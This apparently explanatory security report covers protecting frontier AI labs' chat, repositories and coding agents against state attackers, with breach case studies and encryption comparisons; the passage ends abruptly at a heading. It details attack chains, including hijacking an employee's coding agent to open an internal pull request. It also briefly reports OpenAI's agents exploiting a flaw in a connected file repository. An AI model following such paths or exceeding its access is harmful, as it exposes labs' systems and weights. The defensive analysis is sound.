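# Securing AI labs' chat and engineering tools against state-level attackers

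## Weights, workplace tools and attackers

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run their daily work through a handful of shared tools. Staff talk in workplace chat, a messaging system such as Slack or Microsoft Teams with channels, searchable history, file sharing and connected apps. They keep their software in shared code repositories, test it on automated build systems, and give a growing part of the work to coding agents, which are AI programs that read and change code on their own. The people and accounts that use these tools often also have some path to the files that make up a trained model. Both those files and the knowledge of how to make them are worth stealing. Labs will find it hardest to keep out governments with large hacking and spying services.

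### Weights

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Weights are normally stored in data centers, but Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting them, that some researchers still had copies on their laptops.

A model's weight file is large because it contains so many numbers. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND estimated that the frontier models of the time were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially. This was an outside estimate, since OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. A short chat message is a couple of hundred bytes, so a two-terabyte file is roughly ten billion times larger. The file's size helps the defender, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on outgoing traffic that exploit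 it.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights file itself, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief can then remove the safety training, as Thiergart points out, and the lab has no control over who uses the copy or for what.

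Encryption protects stored weights from a thief who lacks the key, but it can't protect them fully while the model is running. To answer a question, a chip has to multiply the input by the actual weights, so every running copy of the model has the readable numbers somewhere in memory. A lab can at best limit where they are readable. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights stay encrypted until they reach the graphics chip, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for the same thing in more detail in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defense against the strongest state attackers. In their design, data arrives encrypted, only the accelerator (the specialized AI chip) can decrypt it, and the accelerator encrypts it again before the host computer can read anything. Current hardware falls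 short of this. They note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and that the makers of commercial chips do not count physical attacks among the threats they defend against.

Few jobs need direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). Everyone else needs only the model's answers, which a lab can supply through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

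### Algorithmic insights

Knowledge is harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its work on weights, defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after a model's main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve how it uses its running time. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

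These insights are very valuable. According to the same report, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is close to a threefold gain each year.

Insights can also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe can be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, so a thief can copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk. Some insights are bulky and so harder to steal, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. But small ones can be valuable too. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Thiergart makes the same point about secrets that take only a couple of lines of code.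 Many people also need to know these insights. RAND said it concentrated on weights in 2024 partly because a model's architecture fits in one engineer's head and researchers and engineers all over the company work with it.

An attacker can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen insight can improve every model the attacker trains, if the attacker has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this requirement as a real limit on the threat. It does limit criminal gangs, although they could sell what they steal, but it does little to limit China, whose AI companies already train competitive models.

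### A day at a lab

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen (2025) reports that everything at the company ran on Slack and that he received about ten emails during his year there as an engineer. OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and one giant code repository. Anthropic also does much of its day-to-day work in Slack, according to its *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026).

With single sign-on, an employee logs in once to use the chat system, the repository and her other work tools. A central identity service checks her password and second factor, then confirms her identity to each tool. An attacker who gets past that service, through a flaw or otherwise, gains access to all of them. OpenAI's research clusters relied on a Microsoft service of this kind in 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

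Each system she logs in to gives her laptop a session token, a string of characters that proves she has already logged in. Her browser sends the token with every request so that she doesn't have to type her password again. By mid-morning her laptop holds several tokens. Anyone who copies one can usually act as her until it expires, and the second factor doesn't help because she has already passed that check.

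A researcher posts a graph from an overnight experiment to a chat channel. A different mix of training data has made a small model noticeably better, and two colleagues argue about why. The thread now contains an algorithmic insight that is written in plain language and searchable.

She tags the channel's AI agent and asks it to try the new mix on a larger model. The agent can do this because somebody has set up connectors, standing links that let one tool read or act in another. PYMNTS's *Work Management Platform Slack Adds Claude Code* describes how one such product works. The agent reads the surrounding conversation, picks a repository the user has already connected, writes the code and posts a pull request, a proposed change for a colleague to review. It can open only what the user can open. However, a connector has its own credentials, which keep working after she closes her laptop.

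This is now a normal way to write software at the labs. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its internal version of the agent created 65% of its product team's code, and by July the agent was in channels across engineering, support and data science (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that many people there connect their ChatGPT to Slack.

After a colleague approves the change, a set of servers called the build system assembles the code, tests it and packages it to run elsewhere. French-Owen recalls tests at OpenAI that took around half an hour on graphics chips. The build system logs in to the repository with a stored credential, with no human present. It also downloads ready-made components from a package registry, a server that stores software for others to download. Strangers wrote many of those components, and their code runs inside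 the lab on a machine that holds keys.

The finished package goes to a cluster, a large group of accelerators working together, and starts as a job under a machine account. If the job is to fine-tune an existing model, it presents one token to fetch the encrypted weights and another to obtain the key, then loads the decrypted weights onto the chips. The researcher's code, the agent's edits and the strangers' components may all be running in a program that has opened the weights file, even though she never opened it herself. Labs do put barriers at this stage. Maginative lists time-limited access for researchers, multi-party approval for infrastructure changes and separate controls on unreleased weights among OpenAI's measures in 2024.

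In the afternoon another agent watches the run and reports to the channel. Such work has grown fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists monitoring runs among the tasks that researchers increasingly hand over to agents, and estimates that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As a result, much of the activity that a security team must distinguish from an intruder's comes from agents acting with a person's permissions.

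A series of ordinary, approved steps therefore connects a chat message to a program that holds the weights. How many of these steps an outsider could follow depends a good deal on who the outsider is.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level for weights, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights, with matching levels called ISL1 to ISL5.

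| Grade | Typical case | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
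| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

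"State-level" covers the last two rows, OC4 and OC5. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 one. The scale grades operations, and one country can mount both kinds. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of efforts worldwide are run at OC5. A frontier lab should assume it faces OC4 operations. Whether it also faces OC5 depends on how badly some government wants what it has. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the case where a government wants it very badly, and their main example is a lab close to automating AI research.

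The budgets need careful reading because a state that already has a stock of secret software flaws, or people inside a telephone company, does not pay for them again with each target. RAND warns that the marginal cost of an attack can therefore be far below its full price. Experts also understand the upper grades least. The 32 RAND consulted agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases will probably be too low.

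Each grade includes the abilities of every grade beneath it, so an intelligence service with a billion dollars can also use the simple methods available to weaker attackers. This matters for chat because some of the most useful methods require few resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking people into giving access, for example with a convincing message) and compromised software components as feasible even for OC1.

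### What an attacker can do with chat

A lab that wants to keep its chat system needs to know whether an OC4 or OC5 attacker who has taken over one employee's chat account, or the whole chat service, could then copy the weights. It also needs to know which algorithmic insights the attacker would already have. The answers depend on what the attacker uses chat for, and there are four main uses.

The simplest way for an attacker to use chat is to read it, which is enough to steal a lab's insights without a further break-in. A lab can restrict what people discuss where, who can join a channel and how long the history is kept. AI agents make this harder, because an assistant with broad access can repeat restricted material to someone who shouldn't see it, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out. Reading chat doesn't expose the weights, because people don't post two-terabyte files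 in channels.

Attackers can also find credentials in chat. When something breaks, people paste passwords and access keys into messages so that a colleague can get in, and these stay in the history for anyone who searches. Making credentials expire quickly, or work only from an approved device, would reduce this risk considerably, whereas restricting what researchers say about their research would not affect it.

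An attacker who takes over a teammate's chat account can exploit colleagues' trust even if the channel contains no secrets. A request to approve a code change looks routine when it comes from a teammate's real account, in the thread where the team was already discussing the change. If the channel includes an AI agent, the attacker may not need to fool a human. Anthropic says that anyone in a channel can give its agent tasks, that the agent can use whatever tools administrators have granted it there, and that a log records who asked for what. An attacker with a stolen session in that channel can give the agent tasks too. The remedy is to make important approvals require something a chat account cannot supply, such as a physical security key and a second person.

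Finally, an attacker who has stolen data must get it out of the lab's network. Chat is convenient for that because it accepts uploads and constantly exchanges data with outside servers, so one more file attracts little notice. No cap on traffic will catch an insight that fits in a single message, but a lab can notice and block the two thousand one-gigabyte uploads needed to move two terabytes of weights.

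## How attackers get from messages to code

Break-ins usually combine several of these uses of chat. For example, an intruder finds a password in a channel, uses it to log in somewhere else and starts reading again. Security teams call such a sequence an attack path. To trace one, a team records where the attacker entered and stopped, what each step required and what new access it gave. The team then asks which control would have made each step fail. The best step to block is often later than the initial entry, because a lab can't remove every flaw from the programs it runs but can limit what an attacker gains by exploiting one.

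The reason the attacker stopped also matters, and public accounts often leave it unclear. The defender learns something about a barrier that kept the intruder out, but nothing about systems the intruder never tried to reach because they already had enough or chose to go no further.

### OpenAI's internal forum in 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, The Star's reprint of a New York Times article that relied on two people familiar with the incident.

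This attack path is very short. OpenAI has not said publicly how the hacker got in, and the only known step after that was reading the forum, which was enough because the forum itself held information worth stealing.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly. According to The Star, they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterward that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024)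 notes that the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo.

A frontier lab's designs may be worth much more than its customer data, so the usual practice of judging a breach by the customer data lost is a poor fit for these labs. The hacker is believed to have worked alone, which may indicate what happened to the stolen details but is not reassuring. If one private individual could read the forum, an intelligence service with a hundred people and a year to work could have read it too.

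Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a stronger login would have kept the hacker out, because they don't know how the hacker got in. Splitting the discussions among smaller groups would have limited the loss in any case, because one stolen account would have opened only part of the forum. The separation between the forum and the systems that build the models may have held, or the hacker may never have tested it.

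### From a public forum to OpenAI's repository

A much better documented chain comes from July 2026, when three researchers at the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI and then told the company how. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini described the break-in in *Hacking OpenAI*, published under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on Discourse, a widely used forum program. The forum's "Sign in with OpenAI" button drew them because it suggested a link to the company's identity system. The forum itself held no secrets of interest.

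| Step | What it gave the researchers | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a specially made image to the forum | Control of the forum's server | An up-to-date image library, or image processing sealed off from the rest of the server |
| Exploit a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on | ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum | Forum logins that work nowhere else |
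| Use an employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Access to the services that the employee had connected | A new check, such as a physical security key, before a session can use connectors |
| Have Codex propose a code change | A pull request in OpenAI's internal repository | Separate repositories, open only to the people and agents who need them |

The employee whose account they used did not have to click on anything. Anyone who had logged in to the forum was exposed, so training staff to recognize suspicious messages would not have helped.

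The researchers started looking at the forum's image uploads on July 23. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found that the forum's image library lacked some security fixes, but the model could not produce a reliable attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next evening. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) reports that the new model had a working version of the attack in about three hours. By 06:00 UTC on July 25, the team controlled the forum. It sent OpenAI a first report between 08:00 and 10:00, opened the pull request in the afternoon and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 that it had fixed its side of the problem.

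The chain from discovery to repository access took less than 72 hours. In *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, Deutscher (2026) places these events in June, but all the dates in the researchers' own timeline are in July.

Trent puts the AI token bill for Hacktron's whole campaign against OpenAI and many other companies at under $3,000. Three people working for three days on that budget come closest to RAND's OC2 grade, a capable professional with up to $10,000. But the token bill leaves out the researchers' own time, and they had been studying frontier AI companies for some months.

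OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500, which it said was for the flaw in its own systems, since its bounty program excluded tests of the forum. Trent contrasts this sum with what a hostile buyer might have paid for a copy of the repository. Nobody has published a reliable price for such a copy, but a government willing to spend even an OC4 budget of $10 million could have offered more than a thousand times as much as OpenAI paid.

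#### What the researchers could have reached

The researchers made the pull request, a harmless edit, to prove their access without reading any source code. It was number 1,186,742. GitHub, which hosts the repository, numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so more than a million entries had come before it, and one more would not have stood out just by being there.

A single large repository like OpenAI's is called a monorepo. It suits coding agents, which work better when they can search all the related code, but one stolen account may expose a great deal. Deutscher relays a Wall Street Journal report in which sources said the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets," a claim the researchers did not check.

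GitHub lets a company require reviews and automatic tests before anyone merges a change into the main code. Those rules could have kept the researchers' edit out of OpenAI's software, but they would not have stopped an attacker from copying the code for its algorithmic insights. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that such rules restrict what an account can change, not what it can see. GitHub's read permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company can't use them to close off one folder in a monorepo.

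The employee accounts could also have given access to other services. The researchers note that people connect GitHub, Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex, and they describe the scope of what they could in theory have accessed as "huge." An assistant's conversation history is another store of messages that can itself be exposed. Morris reports that in July 2024 an engineer found that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted on their computers, a flaw OpenAI then fixed.

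A lab can trace such paths before an intruder does. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that security teams should start with the credential a coding agent uses, not with the agent. They should find out which repositories that credential can read, which it can change, and whether it can alter the build process, open stored secrets or reach other connected systems. In this case, the lab would have learned from these checks that an employee's Codex account led into the internal repository, but it would have had to study the sign-in system to find that the public forum led to Codex.

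#### Which link mattered most

Trent argues that the sign-on flaw was decisive, and the attack chain supports his view. The image flaw got the researchers into a help forum. If OpenAI had fixed only the image flaw, an attacker could still have taken over the same accounts by breaking into any other service with the same sign-in arrangement. Making forum logins useless outside the forum would have blocked all of those paths.

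The image flaw still matters because similar flaws turned up in tools that labs use every day. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* reports that, in follow-up research, related flaws let the team run its own code on products including Slack and GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that companies run themselves. On Slack, this could leak files. Labs therefore have to consider that an attacker may take over part of the chat service itself, and carefully controlling employees' accounts offers much less protection against that. The GitHub Enterprise attack required a login, but an attacker could use a stolen session.

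Finding and exploiting such flaws is getting faster. Hacktron estimates that an agent built on a frontier model cut the work to between one and three days per target. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads, which should have made them easy to spot, but according to Trent, Hacktron says that only one target in the campaign, the online shopping company Shopify, noticed anything.

OpenAI has since hired Hacktron, the company that broke in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that, under a November 6 agreement, Hacktron will examine the links between OpenAI's systems and outside services, the kind of link it used in its attack. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced separate testing with the security company Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models against OpenAI's defenses.

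### State intrusions at Google and Microsoft

Hacktron stopped at a pull request because it wanted to demonstrate the attack. Two older cases show what attackers working for states did with similar access.

In January 2010 Google announced that some of its intellectual property had been stolen the month before in an attack from China, and that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. China's government rejected the accusation. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora. That April, John Markoff of The New York Times reported how the attack on Google unfolded, citing a person with direct knowledge of the company's investigation.

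The theft of Google's source code began with an instant message to an employee in China. The employee clicked a link in the message, which led to a website that gave the intruders control of the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then a code repository the developers used. They copied source code for Gaia, the system that let users log in once to reach most of Google's services. The theft took less than two days. The intruders do not seem to have taken users' passwords, but with the code they could look for flaws in the login system in their own time.

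Google could not have stopped the first step by patching, because the attackers used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The repository was a better place to stop the attack. McAfee later studied the repository software that many of the victims used and found its default security settings weak. Its researchers said that companies had put little thought into protecting these systems, even though they held some of the companies' most valuable assets. A repository that accepted only approved computers and showed each developer only the necessary code would have greatly limited the damage from the employee's mistake.

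On January 19, 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading some of its corporate email. The US and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It had got in in late November 2023 by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that didn't use multi-factor authentication.

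The test account gave the intruders control of an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to create more applications, gave these access to mailboxes, and read the email of senior executives and of staff in security, legal and other departments. Microsoft said they were at first looking for what the company knew about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. It detected them on January 12, about six or seven weeks after they entered.

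In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group, though removed from the mailboxes, was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems and had reached some source code repositories. Some of the emails contained secrets, such as passwords or keys, that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of compromise in the systems it hosts for customers.

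A second factor on the test account, or removing the old application's permissions, would probably have stopped this attempt before it reached the mailboxes. The stolen messages would have been far less useful for getting into the repositories if staff and customers had not put long-lived secrets in email. Keeping secrets out of messages matters more in chat, where an archive can hold years of messages from everyone in a channel. Once an intruder has copied the archive, changing the victim's password does not invalidate the keys inside it.

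Midnight Blizzard, an intelligence service's hacking group, began its attack by guessing a password, which required no secret software flaw. A lab that prepares only for more sophisticated attacks could be breached the same way.

### Breaches of chat at other companies

Criminals and lone hackers have used chat tools to attack companies that hold no frontier models. These cases are useful because the attackers or prosecutors later explained the steps.

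The attack that led most directly from messages to code happened in 2021 at Electronic Arts, the video game company. A representative of the hackers told Vice's Motherboard that they had paid $10 for a stolen browser cookie, which held a session token for the company's Slack. Once inside, they told IT support they had lost a phone at a party and asked for a new login code. This worked twice. It got them into the company's network, where they found a service developers used to build games. From there they downloaded 780 gigabytes of data, including source code for the soccer game *FIFA 21* and for Frostbite, the software on which many of the company's games run. Electronic Arts said the hackers had not accessed players' data.

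Being in Slack made these hackers look like colleagues, so IT support gave them the access they needed to reach the code. Support staff could have stopped them by insisting on a video call, a manager's confirmation or some other proof that a person with only a chat session could not provide. A session token that worked only on a company laptop would have stopped them earlier.

In the 2024 Disney breach, the attacker stole the chat archive itself. According to the US Justice Department, a California man named Ryan Kramer published a program that claimed to make AI art but secretly gave him access to the computers of people who installed it, including a Disney employee. Kramer found the employee's stored passwords, used them to enter Disney's Slack and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels. He then posed as a Russian activist group, threatened the employee and published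 the data. Disney later decided to stop using Slack for most of its business.

One employee's access was enough to take 1.1 terabytes, about half the size of the two-terabyte weight file in the earlier example. The files went from Slack's servers to Kramer, who was not using a Disney computer, so a cap on traffic leaving Disney's network would have made no difference. Limits on bulk downloads, or a rule that only company devices could log in, would have had to apply at Slack. Similarly, a lab's outbound limit protects the files behind it, but not copies that employees have uploaded to an outside service.

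In the 2025 thefts involving Salesloft, a sales software company, the attacker went the other way, from code to messages. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI assistant that companies use to chat with customers on their websites, not a workplace chat tool. But it had standing connections to those companies' other systems, much like the connectors that labs give their agents. Salesloft said an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, and later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for those connections.

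In August the intruder used the tokens to export records from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which companies use to track sales and support. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated, said the theft may have affected more than 700 organizations. The intruder then searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

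Those 700 organizations had approved a connection to Drift earlier, and the tokens were still valid when someone else used them in August. The attack didn't require any of the organizations to make a mistake that month. Tokens that worked only from Drift's servers, or that could open only the few records Drift needed, would have limited the damage, as would keeping keys out of support messages. An attack on a lab can likewise begin at a supplier whose security the lab doesn't control.

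### Comparing the cases

The table matches the cases to the four uses of chat. Email, forums and support records count as messages because attackers used them in the same ways as chat.

| Case | Reading messages | Finding credentials in them | Exploiting trust | Getting data out | Furthest point known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Aurora), 2009–2010 | None known | None known | Link in an instant message | Source code, copied to an outside server | Code repository |
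| Electronic Arts, 2021 | None known | None known | IT support issued login codes | 780 GB, not through chat | Source code |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Design details | None known | None known | Route unknown | Internal discussions |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Email of executives and staff | Yes, later used to get into other systems | None known | Email and attachments | Some source code |
| Disney, 2024 | Thousands of Slack channels | None known to have led further | None known | 1.1 TB, directly from Slack | Chat archive |
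| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Sales and support records | Yes, including cloud keys | Customers' systems accepted stolen tokens | Bulk export through the connection | Records of many companies |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Possible, not attempted | None needed | Coding agent acted for an employee | Nothing taken | Internal repository |

Four of the seven paths ended in a code repository, and the attackers do not seem to have needed a flaw in the repository software for any of those four. At OpenAI and Electronic Arts, they had a login the systems accepted as genuine. At Microsoft, they had secrets from stolen email. At Google, they came through the computers of developers who already had access. For someone tracing paths in a lab, the list of who and what may log in to the repository is therefore at least as important as the list of known software flaws.

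Labs also need different defenses against attackers who read chat messages and attackers who exploit employees' trust, because stopping one leaves the other possible. Deleting the chat history every night would have done little to stop the Electronic Arts hackers, who needed only a live account and a helpful colleague. A stricter IT desk would have changed nothing at Disney, where the attack relied on reading messages.

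### No known theft of weights through chat

None of these attackers is known to have reached model weights, and no publicly known case involves the theft of a frontier model's weights through workplace chat. In two well-known leaks, the developer had already chosen to share the weights outside the company. Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023 after Meta gave it to outside researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024 through an employee of one of its customers.

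This absence is only slightly reassuring. A successful theft would become public only if the lab noticed it and someone then disclosed it, and the cases above give reason to doubt both. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab would find nothing missing. Most of Hacktron's targets did not notice thousands of strange uploads, and Microsoft, which sells security software, took weeks to find intruders in its executives' mail. OpenAI did notice the 2023 breach, but the public learned of it more than a year later, from a newspaper.

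The absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that one theft in ten becomes public. If three independent thefts had taken place, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. One in ten may be too high for the best state operations, since RAND's experts believe many of them have stayed secret.

If a thief sold access to a stolen model, someone might discover the theft, because the model's answers could resemble the original's. This makes an undetected theft by a criminal gang less likely. A government that used the model only inside its own agencies would run little risk of being caught this way.

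The known cases also don't show that a barrier protected the weights. The Hacktron researchers deliberately stopped without testing how much further they could go. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the code they declined to read, or the employee's other connections, would have given them a way to the weights. Attackers can also start somewhere other than chat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights alone. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's own agents exploited a flaw in a file repository connected to its test environment.

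The past may also be a poor guide because model weights are now more valuable to steal. In 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was asked whether the company's latest technology could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. She answered, "No, probably not," according to The Star's reprint. Models have since become good enough to do in hours the work Hacktron's researchers needed for their attack. A government that saw little reason to mount an OC5 operation to steal the weights of 2023 has a much better reason to mount one now.

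## Securing workplace chat

To protect chat against both snooping and impersonation, a lab has to decide who runs the chat server, how staff log in, what they can post, how long messages are kept, which apps and guests can join, and where staff should talk during a break-in. Most of the safer options take away some search, history or convenience, and staff who lose too much tend to move their conversations to personal phones.

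### Who runs the server and who can read it

With ordinary vendor-hosted chat, a company such as Slack or Microsoft runs the servers and holds the encryption keys. The vendor encrypts messages on its disks, but its software decrypts them whenever someone opens a channel or runs a search. An attacker who takes over the running service can therefore read everything. Hacktron's image flaws, which could leak files from Slack, show that this risk is practical.

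Slack also sells Enterprise Key Management, which depends on a master key in the customer's own Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Slack encrypts messages with data keys from Amazon's key service, using a separate key for each channel and each hour. A customer can therefore cut off a single channel for a single afternoon and leave the rest running. Slack's servers hold each data key in memory for five minutes before requesting it again, so a cutoff takes effect within about five minutes.

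Slack's servers still handle readable text because, according to AWS, they hold each new message unencrypted before encrypting and storing it. Encryption therefore protects a stolen disk or backup, but an attacker who controls the running service can read messages as they arrive and request the keys to old ones. The lab can monitor these key requests, because Amazon logs them in the lab's own account. Copying 90 days of a channel that is busy around the clock takes 2,160 hourly keys, so copying a thousand such channels would leave about two million log entries. An intruder could leave far fewer by copying the search index, because a single organization-wide key protects all of it. The index may hold enough text to reconstruct many of the messages.

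Slack, rather than the customer, may hold the encryption keys for channel names and topics, file names, member profiles and membership lists. Naming a channel after an unpublished training technique could therefore reveal the idea, which is a good reason to use codewords.

Customer keys for Teams protect even less against an intruder at the vendor. Microsoft says the feature covers only stored data and isn't designed to keep its own personnel out. Microsoft also holds a second key, the "availability key," to the same data. The feature mainly helps a customer that leaves the service. When the customer revokes its keys, Microsoft deletes the availability key and the data becomes permanently unreadable.

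Cisco's Webex goes further. The app on the employee's laptop gets a key from a key server and encrypts each message before sending it. With an option called Hybrid Data Security, the customer runs that key server in its own data center, along with the search indexing and compliance checks. Cisco stores only encrypted messages, but it still runs the login service and automatically updates the software on the customer's key server. A spy inside Cisco would need to misuse the login service or the updates to read messages, which is much harder than reading a database. However, the customer risks losing its entire message history if it loses the key database or the configuration file. Webex also added a warning in August 2026 that customers can't move back to Cisco's key service and keep their old messages.

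A lab can also run its own chat server, with software such as Mattermost or Zulip, or with a program that follows the open Matrix standard. No outside company then holds the archive, but the lab's own administrators can read it. Mattermost's *Encryption options* explains that the product does not encrypt messages within its database, so that users can search and compliance staff can run reports. Disk encryption helps if someone steals the disk, but not if they take over the running server. Zulip warns that anyone with root access (full control of the machine) can read messages and change the history. An intruder with that access could forge a colleague's approval.

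Self-hosting puts the chat server inside the lab's defenses, which can help an attacker who breaks into the server reach other internal systems. Chat servers also fetch web pages and images to preview links, so an attacker may be able to post a link that makes the server contact a private system on the same network. Zulip sends most of these requests through a filter that refuses private addresses. A lab should also put the server in its own network zone, with no route to the build system or the clusters.

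#### End-to-end encryption

In end-to-end encrypted chat, only the members' devices hold the keys needed to read messages. Signal and WhatsApp work this way, as does Matrix in rooms with encryption turned on. The server passes along messages it can't read, so an attacker who takes it over can't read them either. Slack considered this design and rejected it because it would have slowed the product and disabled some features. For example, searches can cover only the messages stored on the user's device. A server also can't scan encrypted messages for leaked passwords, and a connected app can read them only if it joins the conversation and receives its own keys.

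The server still records who talks to whom and when. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a forensic study of a widely used Matrix server program, examines how far an investigator could reconstruct users' timelines, relationships and habits from these records alone. An intruder could try the same. Element's *Hiding room metadata from servers* describes a proposal to encrypt Matrix room names and topics as well, although the server would still need access to the rules on who may join.

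The encryption itself can have flaws. *Practically exploitable Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Matrix* (2022) described attacks that a malicious server could use to break Matrix's confidentiality guarantees. *Send and Pretend* (2026) examined weaknesses in WhatsApp and Signal that can leave members of one group with different versions of the same conversation. An engineer who sees an approval in a group chat therefore can't be certain that the rest of the group saw it too.

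Encryption also doesn't protect a group chat from a member who shouldn't be in it. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where officials were discussing strikes on Yemen. The journalist received the group's encrypted messages like any other member.

| Hosting | Who holds the keys | If someone hacks the vendor | If someone hacks an administrator | If someone hacks a laptop |
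|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | Vendor | All messages exposed | Exports and private channels may be exposed | Everything that employee can open |
| Vendor-hosted, customer-managed keys | Customer holds the master key; vendor uses it | Stolen disks unreadable; running service exposed until the customer cuts it off | Same as above, though a separate key administrator can cut off access | Same |
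| Vendor-hosted, customer-run key server | Customer | Messages safe unless the attacker also subverts login or software updates | Compliance search can expose messages | Same |
| Self-hosted | Customer | Vendor has no messages, but could ship a malicious update | All messages exposed, and open to alteration | Same |
| End-to-end encrypted | Members' devices | Contacts and timing exposed; text safe unless the app is malicious | Old text safe; attacker may try to add a member or device | Everything stored on that device |

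The last column hardly changes because whoever controls a laptop can see what its owner sees. A lab that moves to a better key system but leaves its laptops poorly secured therefore blocks only the harder attacks.

### How an archive undid Signal's encryption

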